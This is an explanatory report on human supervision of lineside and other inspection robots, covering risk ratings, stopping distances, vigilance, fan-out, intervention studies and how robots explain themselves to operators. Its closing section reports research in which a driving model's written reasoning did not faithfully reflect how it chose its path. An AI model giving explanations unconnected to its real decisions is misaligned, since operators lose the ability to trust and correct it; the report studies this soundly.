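A detectable failure is one that ordinary monitoring equipment catches easily or that is obvious to a person, at the time or soon afterwards. An undetectable failure may take deep analysis to find, or may be "plausible but wrong", and it can go unnoticed until it starts to affect other systems. Adelard accepts that operators can help to detect some AI failures, but they will not be able to see others, so "it cannot be assumed that they will intervene". A developer therefore cannot move a failure to the upper row just by adding a human supervisor.

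The ratings leave out how often failures occur, because Adelard considers this hard to estimate for AI. They also concern control and instrumentation systems that help run a nuclear plant, so they apply to an inspection robot only by analogy. Unlike a plant controller, which has fixed connections to known equipment, a robot can carry a hazard to a new place.

With that caution, the tables are useful for the lineside robot. Straying towards the track is a detectable failure if a separate sensor measures the distance. A missed landslip is undetectable in Adelard's sense, like a missed crack in a pier. If engineers continue to inspect the slope in other ways, the miss might have only a minor impact, which gives a medium rating. But if the railway stops those inspections because it has the robot, the impact could become significant and the rating high.

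Adelard advises ONR to develop and try out methods for systems up to "limited control" before tackling full autonomy. It also proposes deploying simpler and less critical systems first. By analogy, a railway might begin with a robot that can only slow down or stop on a route that a person has approved, and later consider one that plans its own route. Adelard's route map still includes fully autonomous AI that has a safe state and a simpler system checking its decisions.

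### ALARP and trials

The supervision arrangement can still change under the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) test after the developer has dealt with each hazard. Anderson and Dennis expect a comparison of several design options, and workshop participants wanted an early safety case to include one.

In the invented railway example, the shared camera leaves about 0.055 unprotected encounters a year. Adding a second operator who watches the same video, and who makes independent mistakes when the picture is clear, would reduce this only to about 0.050. Giving the automatic stop its own sensor, with the same overall failure rate, would reduce it to 0.01. The sensor removes roughly ten times as much risk without the cost of another salary, so a dutyholder would have difficulty justifying to an inspector a decision to hire the second operator and reject the sensor.

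The comparison should include the risk of doing the job without a robot. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If AI does the handling, the risk that it damages the cabinet may be negligible compared with the radiation risk that workers avoid. The regulators still advise designers to plan for recovery. Adelard adds that automation may be impossible to justify if its failures, or the work of recovering from them, are much more dangerous than the original task. For example, a lineside robot might be hard to justify if it saved twenty short walks a year but needed three difficult rescues beside the track.

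Practitioners then run trials to replace assumptions with measurements. About 300 trials in a row without a failure would give 95% confidence that the automatic stop fails less than 1 time in 100, if the trials resemble real encounters. Trials in dry summer weather, for example, reveal little about how the stop performs with a muddy lens in November. The operator needs testing too, preferably late in a shift and without advance warning of each encounter.

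Early trials can use closer supervision than the final arrangement. Adelard suggests that a new AI system might act only on request at first and gain more autonomy later. A paper on maritime autonomy published by RINA, the Royal Institution of Naval Architects, proposes assuring ships in increments and gradually widening the conditions in which they may operate. The three regulators also mention returning functions from AI to people when monitoring reveals a problem. After retraining, an AI component can behave differently in situations that seem unrelated to the change, so Adelard expects extensive new tests and perhaps a new hazard analysis.

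### How projects have treated people's roles

Development projects often give the human steps less attention than the technical ones. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) reviews 22 demonstration projects that a University of York programme had supported. Two involved inspection drones, and the others ranged from farm robots and ships to hospital software.

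Only one project had used a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools and organisation around the technology. That project, on AI for the Welsh ambulance service, used observations and interviews to see how the software would fit into the work. More projects had consulted users or other interested groups. Some had used STPA, including projects on quarrying and manufacturing, but only a minority took a human-centred approach to safety.

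The label "human-centred" was also unreliable. A car project used it for software that predicted how drivers would take back control. Preston and colleagues agreed that the project had studied how driver and machine interact and had involved users in its evaluation, but they considered this too narrow for the label. They said handover is difficult, especially when the person has not been actively involved. They also warned that people who move from doing a job to supervising it may lose skills, become overloaded or feel displaced.

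The review covers only one programme, from the reviewers' own university, and relies partly on their judgement in hindsight of what each project could have gained. It did not compare accident rates, so it cannot show that the ambulance project's approach produced a safer system, but it shows how easily a technically careful project can leave the operator's job undefined. For the lineside robot, a study of the work system might find that the operator also answers the depot's telephone, which an analysis of the robot's software would not reveal.

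### Supervision as a default

When there is little evidence, adding supervision seems the cautious choice. A person may notice a hazard that the analysis missed, such as smoke from a wheel bearing. Adelard says supervision can limit risk by restricting the AI's authority or cross-checking its output. For safety-critical uses, it suggests one restriction might be to forbid full autonomy without effective human supervision.

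Supervision is nominal rather than effective when an operator is on the rota but lacks the time, information or attention to intervene. The three regulators warn that people may come to trust a system that usually works well and stop monitoring it, so they are no longer an effective backup. On this view, nominal supervision is worse than none because it gives everyone else false confidence.

The railway figures help show when that is true. An operator who misses 9 encounters in 10 still does a little good if the failures are independent, reducing unprotected encounters from 0.1 to 0.09 a year. The harm comes when the developer believes that the operator misses only 1 in 10 and therefore accepts a cheaper stop that fails 1 time in 10. The safety case then predicts 0.1 unprotected encounters a year, but the real figure is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the better stop with nobody watching.

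Supervision can also add hazards. An operator who has to keep the robot in sight may have to stand beside the railway, which the robot was meant to prevent. An operator who intervenes at the wrong moment can stop the robot on a crossing.

The objection to nominal supervision applies more strongly to relying on an operator in the safety case than to having one. It seems reasonable to supervise a new robot closely while claiming little or no risk reduction from the operator until trials support it. If the safety case fails without that claim, the developer needs better protection or an easier task. If the safety case holds without it, the robot may still have an operator, but attention is limited, and someone who has to watch hours of uneventful video as a precaution may be slower to call the signaller when the robot breaks down on the line.

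## Whether a person can notice a problem and act in time

Before running any trials, developers can check whether an operator could stop the robot in time to avoid a collision. They need to know how far away a hazard becomes visible on the operator's screen, how fast the robot travels and brakes, and how much time passes between the camera capturing the hazard and the brakes coming on.

### The stopping condition

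Suppose a robot is driving towards a fallen branch at a steady speed, v. The video takes time to reach the operator, who then has to notice the branch and decide to stop the robot. The command takes time to travel back. The robot keeps moving throughout, so it travels a distance of v times the sum of these four delays.

Then it brakes. If it slows at a constant rate, a, it takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels another v²/(2a). The robot therefore stops in time if:

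visible distance ≥ v × (video delay + noticing + deciding + command delay) + v²/(2a)

In an invented example, a branch becomes visible from 6 metres away, and the robot brakes at 1 m/s². The video takes 1 second to reach the operator, who takes 2.5 seconds to notice the branch and 1.5 seconds to decide what to do. The command takes another second to reach the robot, so the total delay is 6 seconds.

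| Speed | Distance during the delays | Braking distance | Total | Stops within 6 m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 6 m | 0.5 m | 6.5 m | No |
| 0.75 m/s | 4.5 m | About 0.3 m | About 4.8 m | Yes |
| 0.5 m/s | 3 m | About 0.1 m | About 3.1 m | Yes |

The highest speed that passes solves 6v + v²/2 = 6, which gives v = √48 − 6, or about 0.93 m/s. That speed leaves no margin, so a developer would want to stay well below it.

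Most of the stopping distance comes from the delays. At 1 m/s, cutting one second from them would shorten that distance by 1 metre, and the robot would stop half a metre before the branch. With brakes twice as strong but the same delays, it would stop only 0.25 metres sooner and still hit the branch.

The condition also assumes that the hazard stays still. If a track worker walks towards the robot at 1.4 m/s while it travels at 0.5 m/s, they close a 6-metre gap in just over 3 seconds, before the stop command arrives. An operator who could stop the robot before it hit a stationary branch would be too late to stop it before it reached the worker.

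Engineers can measure the video and command delays, which are much longer over an underwater acoustic link, but the time a person takes to notice something is harder to determine. At 0.5 m/s, the robot in the example stops in time if the delays total no more than 11.75 seconds. With the other delays unchanged, the operator has about 8 seconds to notice the branch. That is plenty of time for someone watching the screen and expecting a hazard, but it may not be enough for someone who has been watching video of grass for two hours.

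### Attention during a long watch

In 1948, Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for rare signals. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, review the research that followed. The longer people watch, the less likely they are to detect a brief target, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's participants watched a simulated radar display, and their accuracy fell markedly within the first 30 minutes, according to *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control*.

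Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the vigilance decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still in dispute. People may lose sensitivity, so that a tired operator can no longer tell a crouching person from a post. Or they may become more cautious about responding, so that the operator can still tell the difference but wants to be surer before pressing stop. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes recent arguments that caution explains much of the decline, and that motivation and effort contribute more to it than tired senses do. If so, a manager who complains about needless stops could make operators slower to respond to real hazards.

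Judging how well someone detects hazards requires knowing their false alarm rate as well as how many hazards they catch. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment in which participants stayed awake for a long period and tried to detect undersea threats, with software highlighting possible targets. They caught about 80% of the threats throughout, but their false alarm rate was also about 80% at first and about 72% later, so they reported a threat almost as often when there was none. The highlighting had not improved their detection even when they were rested.

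Laboratory results apply better to some inspection hazards than to others. A robot stuck against a wall stays there, so even an inattentive operator will eventually see it. A track worker who steps into view for two seconds is more like Mackworth's brief targets. The operator of a reliable robot may also go for weeks without seeing a real hazard, which no laboratory session can reproduce.

### Relying on a robot that usually works

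Situation awareness is the operator's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, an operator might know that the lineside robot has stopped, has lost its position and may turn towards the track when it restarts. An operator who knows only that it has stopped may restart it without checking.

Long periods of routine make this knowledge hard to maintain. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes operators whose attention drifts during uneventful monitoring and whose mental workload then jumps when they have to intervene quickly. Displaying more information may not help, because the effort of reading it can cancel out the benefit.

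Reliable automation gives people a reason to pay less attention. In 2014 a group of psychologists combined 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, written by members of the group (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues), restates the result. While the automation worked, more automation was associated with better performance and a lower workload. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had poorer situation awareness. The group named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

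The 2014 analysis expressed these relationships as rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. The average correlation between the amount of automation and performance was +0.51 in routine conditions and −0.34 when people had to take over after a breakdown. In a subset of six experiments where the more automated version both analysed information and chose actions, the correlation after a breakdown was −0.90. The subset is small, but it suggests that an engineer who decides what to do about each crack the software highlights may be better prepared for the software's mistakes than one who receives a finished repair list.

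The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on licensed nuclear crews in a full power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and they performed no worse when something failed. Jamieson and Skraaning took this as further reason to doubt models based on simple tasks.

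Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. The failure was a plant valve that did not close, while the computerised procedures that helped the crews kept working. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current readings. Each condition had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings suggested they felt more out of touch with more automation. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the question remained open for real workplaces.

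Their point about the valve seems the most important for inspection robots. Good automation may well help an operator deal with a flooded tunnel or a blocked path. The operator's harder job is to notice that the robot itself has gone wrong, which the nuclear experiment did not test. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.) found that workload fell as automation increased in a complex control task, even during disruption, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. A similar caution applies here, because disruption to the work is not necessarily a failure of the automation.

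Studies of partly automated cars also disagree about drivers' workload. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some that found it about the same as in manual driving and others that found it moved to an unsuitable level. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often when the system was on. This disagreement is another reason to test operators with the actual robot.

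### How many robots one person can supervise

Inspection robots are cheaper to run if one operator can look after several. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich proposed estimating how many robots one operator can handle, called fan-out, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again.

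fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 3 + 1 = 4. The operator helps the four robots in turn, which takes 12 minutes. By then the first robot has worked alone for 9 minutes and needs help again.

This schedule keeps the operator constantly busy and works only if the robots call one after another. If two call at once, the second waits 3 minutes, and if all four do, the last waits 9 minutes. The next table comes from a standard queueing model in which calls arrive at random and the two times vary around the same averages of 9 and 3 minutes.

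| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots working at any moment, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 0.8 minutes | 1.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 |
| 4 | 79% | 3.1 minutes | 2.4 |

The fourth robot adds less than half a robot's worth of work. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is three robots, because a fourth would push the operator above 70%.

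Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time. With a 3-minute wait, the fan-out falls from 4 to 9 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 2.5. They counted both the time vehicles wait in queues and the time they wait because an operator does not realise that they need attention. The second delay can last from seconds to minutes and can result from boredom as well as overload.

They tested the correction in a simulation in which each operator supervised four military drones. Including the waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting occurred because operators lost situation awareness. Even with highly automated drones that left the operator only exceptions to handle, the prediction fell by 36%. The better automation shortened the queues, but operators still missed problems.

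The basic formula has other weaknesses. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two take longer as the fleet grows, so an interaction time measured with one robot is too short for ten. They also found that neglect times measured in advance were too long, because people intervened before robots got stuck or did not trust them with long tasks. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, also considers the older models too optimistic, partly because they do not separate what a robot can do from how its operator behaves.

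Estimates for actual robots and tasks vary widely. In a simulated search-and-rescue task, *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out (the number of robots one operator can handle) of 1.66 for a robot without its own planning ability and 2.30 for one with it. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the load on one person helping ten robots that are learning to handle objects. In the most demanding of four tasks, each robot needed 42 seconds of help in about 23 minutes, so ten would occupy the operator 31% of the time, compared with 8.5% in the easiest task. These figures are extrapolated from a test of one robot, and the paper warns that averages do not rule out simultaneous alerts or long waits.

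A robot that has stopped on grass can wait 3 minutes for help, but one moving towards a track cannot, and its operator may be looking at another screen. Fan-out is therefore useful for planning how many stopped or confused robots a person can deal with, provided that each robot can avoid collisions by itself. It is not a sound basis for deciding how many robots a person can keep from crashing.

### When people choose to step in

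An operator who is watching closely still has to decide whether the robot needs help. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied this decision at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The participants were 27 staff and PhD students from CSIRO and Monash University. Based on their experience of robotics and similar simulations, 11 were classed as novice, 11 as intermediate and 5 as experienced.

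Each participant watched a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. The designers had planned a difficulty in each one, such as the robot jamming in a narrow passage or failing on a slope. Participants saw the robot's camera pictures and a map that grew as it travelled. They could intervene once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint, a spot on the map for the robot to drive to. The simulation then ended, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered. They compared the time of each intervention with a reference time, 10 seconds after the robot became stuck at the planned point.

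Novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced users, and their timing varied less. They responded to obvious signs such as the robot stopping or approaching a wall. The other two groups gave the robot more time to recover by itself. One intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes recovered in that time.

The experienced users also gave better directions, pointing the robot away from the trouble. The others often pointed it the wrong way, in one case into a narrow tunnel where it would struggle. The robot covered significantly more ground after help from intermediate or experienced users than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference.

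In the third tunnel, the robot did better without people. It made good progress until late in the mission, when it chose a long passage it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected this. The robot was moving normally, so nothing on the screen looked like a fault.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their ability. Of the 19 who rated their confidence out of 10, novices averaged 7.0, experienced users 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. A supervisor who assigned robots to whoever seemed most confident would sometimes choose a novice over a more capable intermediate.

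All but two participants said they would help if the robot asked, and the other two had no preference. Most preferred that the robot ask for help rather than leave them to decide when to step in. This preference looked stronger among novices, but expertise had no statistically significant effect on it.

The study has several limits, some of which Jiang and colleagues point out. Five experienced users are too few to represent experts in general. The robot's behaviour up to the intervention was recorded, which made the comparison fair but prevented participants from trying a small correction and seeing its effect. Participants could also intervene only once per tunnel, which gave them a reason to wait. Because something went wrong in every tunnel, the study provides little evidence about people who watch for hours while nothing happens.

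Waiting was usually sensible in these tunnels because a stuck robot only lost time. Beside a railway, waiting could be dangerous. Operators who have learned to let a robot recover on its own need to know where on the site they should not wait.

### One supervisor and four robots underground

The CSIRO tunnels came from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US defence research agency competition in which robots searched underground courses for objects such as backpacks and mannequins. Only one person per team could control the robots once they were inside. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) describes how the supervisor of Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, spent the 60-minute final in September 2021.

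The team described in *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) first planned for very little human involvement. Field runs showed that quick help from the supervisor was sometimes valuable, and at the first event the supervisor saw that robots were reporting some objects wrongly. The team then added a joystick and a way to send a robot to a chosen point.

In the final, the supervisor had two wheeled robots and two Spots. Apart from launching them, the supervisor took over by joystick five times:

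| Purpose | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter a narrow cave corridor | 240 seconds | Succeeded |
| Drive through fog | 598 seconds | Succeeded |
| Keep a robot from leaving the course | 24 seconds | Succeeded, probably unnecessary |
| Take a Spot down stairs | 200 seconds | Failed because the radio link was intermittent |
| Keep another robot from leaving the course | 21 seconds | Succeeded, probably unnecessary |

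These interventions took about 18 minutes in total, or 30% of the mission. The drives through the corridor and the fog led to eight of the team's 18 points, and the team finished third. The drive through the fog took ten minutes, during which the other robots had to operate largely on their own.

The supervisor was also the analyst. The robots' own reports scored 11 points. The supervisor added two by correcting the position of reported objects and five by spotting objects in the video that the software had missed. But the robots passed six objects that nobody reported. Information about three of them reached the supervisor, who missed it because of the workload. The robots saw the other three where they had no communication link.

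Problems also occurred at the same time. One Spot slipped on wet-looking rock and fell 22 seconds after the supervisor started trying to drive the other Spot down the stairs. The supervisor probably could not have prevented the fall, but nobody else was available to respond. Biggie and colleagues had limited the fleet to four robots because with more, the supervisor might not have been able to deal properly with any one robot's problems.

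The supervisor was well practised and had good reason to stay alert for a single hour, and the course had no bystanders. An inspection operator on a night shift would have a calmer job but might notice less. The result still supports having a person available for difficult situations, such as fog, that the robots could not plan their way through. It gives less support to having one person drive robots and look for missed objects at the same time.

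### Giving the operator more time

Slowing the robot down has the most direct effect because it reduces both parts of the stopping distance. Olsen and Goodrich note that it also lengthens neglect time. They consider this a poor trade-off if the robot's job is to reach a destination quickly, but think it might work well if the job is to examine things along the way, which is encouraging for inspection. But a robot that travels at 0.5 m/s instead of 1 m/s takes 12 seconds rather than 6 to clear a 6-metre track crossing, and 67 minutes rather than 33 to survey 2 kilometres, so the operator has to watch for twice as long. Limiting speed only where visibility is poor or people are nearby would avoid much of this extra time.

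If an onboard automatic stop can detect the branch and apply the brakes within half a second, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs only 1 metre to stop, compared with 6.5 metres when a remote operator stops it. Team MARBLE's run gives some practical support for leaving this job to the robot, because all four robots avoided collisions for the whole hour and the Spots kept away from drop-offs without help. However, one run on one course does not establish a failure rate. An automatic stop also cannot act on a hazard that its sensor does not recognise.

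**Alerts from the robot.** An alert can help an operator notice a problem sooner, especially when several robots compete for attention. Most of the CSIRO participants wanted alerts but did not try them, so their answers are evidence that they would like alerts, not that alerts improve performance. The undersea experiment suggests that highlighting possible targets may not improve detection. A robot also cannot alert the operator to a problem it cannot detect, such as its wrong turn in the third CSIRO tunnel. Alerts probably work best for faults that equipment can measure, such as when the robot loses track of its position or its wheels turn without moving it.

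**Shorter shifts.** In laboratory tasks that require continuous watching, accuracy falls within 30 minutes. This is a reason to change operators often, though the right interval for an inspection robot may be different. At each change, the new operator has to learn where every robot is and what it was doing, which might be easier between missions or while the robots are in a safe state. Someone who only answers alerts may not need such short shifts, but can still lose track of what is happening.

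**Practice.** Team MARBLE rehearsed full missions in a mine, a university building and a parking garage, partly to make the supervisor's performance more consistent under pressure. Biggie and colleagues credit this practice for the team's quick, repeatable robot launches, although they had no unpractised team for comparison. CSIRO's experienced users gave better directions than the novices, which also suggests that familiarity helps, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis trained people on automation failures beforehand, so the analysis cannot show how much such training would reduce the lumberjack effect. Useful practice for an inspection team would include failures that look normal on the screen, such as a robot driving smoothly along the wrong side of a fence.

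## What the robot tells the operator

An operator who looks back at the screen after a quiet hour has to work out what the robot is doing before deciding whether to stop it. Good messages shorten that work. The lineside robot might send these:

| What the operator needs to know | Example message |
|---|---|
| State | Stopped on grass at post 14, 4 metres from the nearest rail. Battery 62%. |
| Current goal | Surveying the slope from post 12 to post 20 for landslips. |
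| Next action | Will enter the track crossing in 40 seconds. |
| Confidence | Possible landslip at post 16. Low confidence: long grass hides the foot of the slope. |
| Limit reached | Slope ahead is 17 degrees. The limit is 15. |
| Reason for a behaviour | Turned back at post 18 because the gap in the fence is too narrow. |
| Help needed | Left wheel stuck. Approve reversing or send a recovery team. Battery lasts 50 minutes. |

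Together these messages support the operator's situation awareness. Reporting the next action gives the operator a chance to object before the robot moves, though a designer might leave it out because nothing has happened yet.

A confidence message has to state what the confidence refers to. The robot may be sure of its position but unsure whether a dark patch is a landslip, and the operator can't tell from "confidence 80%" which of the two is meant.

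Rules may also require a robot to notify its operator when it reaches a limit. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) quotes a draft of the IMO's code for autonomous ships, under which a ship that went outside its operating limits had to enter a predefined fallback state and notify its operator. The paper also cites early experiments on automated inland vessels, which suggest that people may need more than 20 seconds to take control even in simple scenarios. An alert should therefore state how much time the operator has and what the robot will do if nobody answers.

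Most people in the CSIRO study wanted the robot to ask for help, but they may not want a reason for everything it does. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a study in which volunteers considered the actions of a robot in a pictured kitchen. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. If half of people wanted one at a given level of surprise, about three-quarters would want one at the next. A robot cannot easily measure surprise, but it can detect that it has left its planned route. It could explain detours and unplanned stops automatically, and explain other actions on request.

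### Ranking messages by urgency

A message is urgent if harm will follow soon unless somebody acts. "Stopped, battery flat" is routine when the robot is on the grass but urgent when it is on a track crossing, so a fixed priority for each type of fault will sometimes be wrong.

Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *See Something, Say Something*, built an indoor patrol robot that takes context into account. A language model receives a description of the scene and gives a risk score from 0 to 10, which determines the rest:

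| Risk score | Style of message | Who receives it | Audible alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Inquiry | People nearby | No |
| 5–7 | Alert | People nearby and remote staff | Yes |
| 8–10 | Urgent | People nearby, remote staff and a coordination system | Yes |

The robot gives a knife a low hazard score in a kitchen where someone is preparing food and a high one in a corridor. In more than 60 runs, it identified hazards with 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for a version that rated each object the same everywhere. Its messages had the expected urgency in 82% of cases. Oza and colleagues report 82% trust, 85% understanding of the messages and a 78% preference for the new system in a user study.

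The comparison was easy to win because the baseline treated a kitchen knife as an emergency, which will annoy people. Oza and colleagues acknowledge that a simple rule based on location would have been a stronger baseline. The participants were also bystanders who did not have to act on the messages. Each message took about 12 seconds on average to produce, in which time a person walking at 1.4 m/s covers nearly 17 metres. The system is therefore fast enough to report someone lying on the floor, but too slow to prevent a collision.

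The formula that Oza and colleagues give for the robot's objective adds a penalty for alarm fatigue to the expected harm from hazards. Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after too many needless ones. An invented example shows how it can make a more sensitive alarm less safe. Suppose the lineside robot assesses 1,000 situations a week, of which 2 are dangerous:

| | Sensitive alarm | Less sensitive alarm |
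|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations that trigger it | 2 | 1.8 |
| Harmless situations that trigger it | About 20 | About 2 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 11 | Nearly half |
| Alarms the operator answers in time | 60% | 95% |
| Dangerous situations handled in time | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The less sensitive alarm misses one danger in ten, but the operator handles more dangers overall because the alarm is usually worth answering. If the operator answered 90% of the sensitive alarms in time, however, the sensitive setting would be slightly better, with 1.8 dangers handled a week. A team therefore needs to measure the response rate in trials before choosing a threshold.

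Designers can also reduce the number of alarms without missing any dangers by combining those that share a cause. A failing battery may trigger separate warnings for low voltage, reduced speed and a weak radio signal. One message about the battery would be more useful than three warnings that the operator has to connect to each other.

### How MIRIAM answers a question

MIRIAM is a chat interface for autonomous underwater vehicles, developed by Heriot-Watt University with the software company SeeByte. It runs beside a map of the mission, and the operator can type a question such as why a vehicle is spiralling upwards. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, and a longer paper from the same year describe how it produces an answer:

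1. An expert watches videos of missions and explains aloud what the vehicle is doing and why.
2. The researchers turn these reasons into a decision tree. Under "spiralling up", for example, one branch is getting a GPS fix and another is moving to a safe depth.
3. When the operator asks a question, software uses written rules to identify the vehicle and behaviour in question.
4. MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's current status and history, finds the possible reasons and calculates its confidence in each.
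5. A template puts the reasons into words, with a label for confidence: high above 80%, medium from 40% to 80%, and low below 40%.

In one example, the operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling up, and MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, each with medium confidence. The vehicle may be surfacing to check its position by GPS, because GPS signals do not travel far through water, or it may only be changing depth. When the operator asks again later, more data has arrived over the slow underwater link, and MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. MIRIAM can also explain why something has not happened, for example that the vehicle may not take a GPS fix during this part of its route.

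The developers chose templates because customers in the military and energy sectors preferred predictable wording. Users also said informally that words such as "likely" might reduce their confidence in the system. That would be a poor reason to hide uncertainty, because an operator should have less confidence in an uncertain answer.

The labels are useful only if they are accurate. The developers set the 80% and 40% boundaries in consultation with the expert. A team could check them by comparing past answers with what the vehicle was actually doing. If only 60% of the high-confidence answers were correct, the label would mislead operators. The tree is also limited to reasons the expert thought of, so MIRIAM may give a familiar reason for a new fault.

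### Several short reasons or one detailed reason

*Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) tested different styles of answer on 21 specialists who worked with software for underwater vehicles. Three groups of seven watched the same three mission videos, but each group saw different answers in the chat window. Participants then rated how well the answers helped them understand how the vehicles worked and what the vehicles were doing.

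| Style of answer | Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, briefly worded | 5.86 | 72% |
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.31 | 77% |
| One reason, in detail | 5.00 | 68% |

The group given several brief reasons gave significantly higher ratings for understanding than the other two groups did. The differences in trust were not statistically significant. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that the specialists already knew the details, so reading them took effort for little benefit.

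The second video shows why giving only one reason can be a problem. MIRIAM's most likely explanation changed between the first answer and the second. The system seemed inconsistent to people who had seen only one reason, whereas the others had seen both possibilities from the start. But by the third video, the single-reason group gave the highest ratings for understanding how the vehicles worked, so the disadvantage of giving one reason may not last through a long mission.

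This is modest evidence for brief lists. Each group had only seven people, and the analysis combined each person's ratings from three videos, which are not independent. No group received a single brief reason, so the experiment could not test the shortest style. More importantly, nobody checked whether participants had understood correctly, so a specialist who confidently misread the vehicle's behaviour could still have given a 7.

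### Explaining a failed mission

Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) tested understanding directly in a later experiment, reported in *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*. They showed members of the public videos of a simulated inspection robot at a petrol station. The robot failed its mission in five of the seven videos. Participants identified what had happened, read an explanation and then answered again, rating their confidence each time. The researchers analysed 238 sets of responses.

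The explanations varied in whether they included the cause of the failure and the history of the mission. For a robot with a low battery, they worked roughly like this:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Its goal was to go from A to B | Little change | Little change |
| It could not follow its path | No significant change | Little change |
| It set off, slowed down, stopped and could not continue | No significant change | Rose |
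| It could not follow its path because its battery was low | Rose | Rose |
| It set off, then slowed down and stopped because its battery was low | Rose | Rose |

Telling people the robot's history without the cause made them more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy fell slightly, though not significantly. A detailed account of how the robot slowed and stopped may feel informative even though it only describes what people have already seen. Giving both the history and the cause produced the highest trust, but the cause alone was enough to improve accuracy.

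The participants were not operators, and Robb and colleagues note that experts might prefer something shorter. An urgent message could reasonably give the cause first, with the history available underneath.

### "Why", "why not" and "what if"

*Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation* (Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of explanation for simulated marine robots. A causal explanation gives the reason for an action, a contrastive one explains why the robot did not do something else, and a counterfactual one describes what it would do if something changed. Twenty-one people from robotics companies and universities watched missions and answered three-option questions, so guessing would score about 33%.

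| Type of question | Causal | Contrastive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 76% | 70% | 60% |
| The robot's internal state | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Positions and surroundings | 47% | 78% | 77% |
| Reasons for decisions | 100% | 76% | 55% |

Causal explanations gave the best overall score but the worst on positions and surroundings, perhaps partly because they appeared automatically as captions. Participants chose questions to get the other two types, which may have given them more time to take in the scene. The study also had no group that watched the video without explanations. People can learn a lot from the video alone, so scoring better than random guessing does not show that the explanations helped.

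In a second test, 70% of choices favoured templates written by experts, and 15% favoured text from a language model. But participants saw two templates and only one model-written explanation each time, so picking at random among the three would have favoured templates 67% of the time. Templates received 82% of the choices that favoured one type or the other. People probably did prefer the templates, but less strongly than the gap between 70% and 15% suggests. The language models were also small ones from 2023, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models write.

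### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation can be clear and plausible without giving the real reason for an action. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves what a robot does, and faithful if it reflects how the robot chose its action. Suppose an inspection robot reports that it turned left to avoid a puddle. If it still turns left after someone removes the puddle, the explanation was not faithful.

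Foutter and colleagues studied driving software that writes out its reasoning before choosing a path. They compared two versions of the software on 200 driving scenes, one with extra training to drive better and one without. The version with extra training often chose a better path even when its written reasoning was no better or had become worse, so the reasoning was only loosely connected to the driving.

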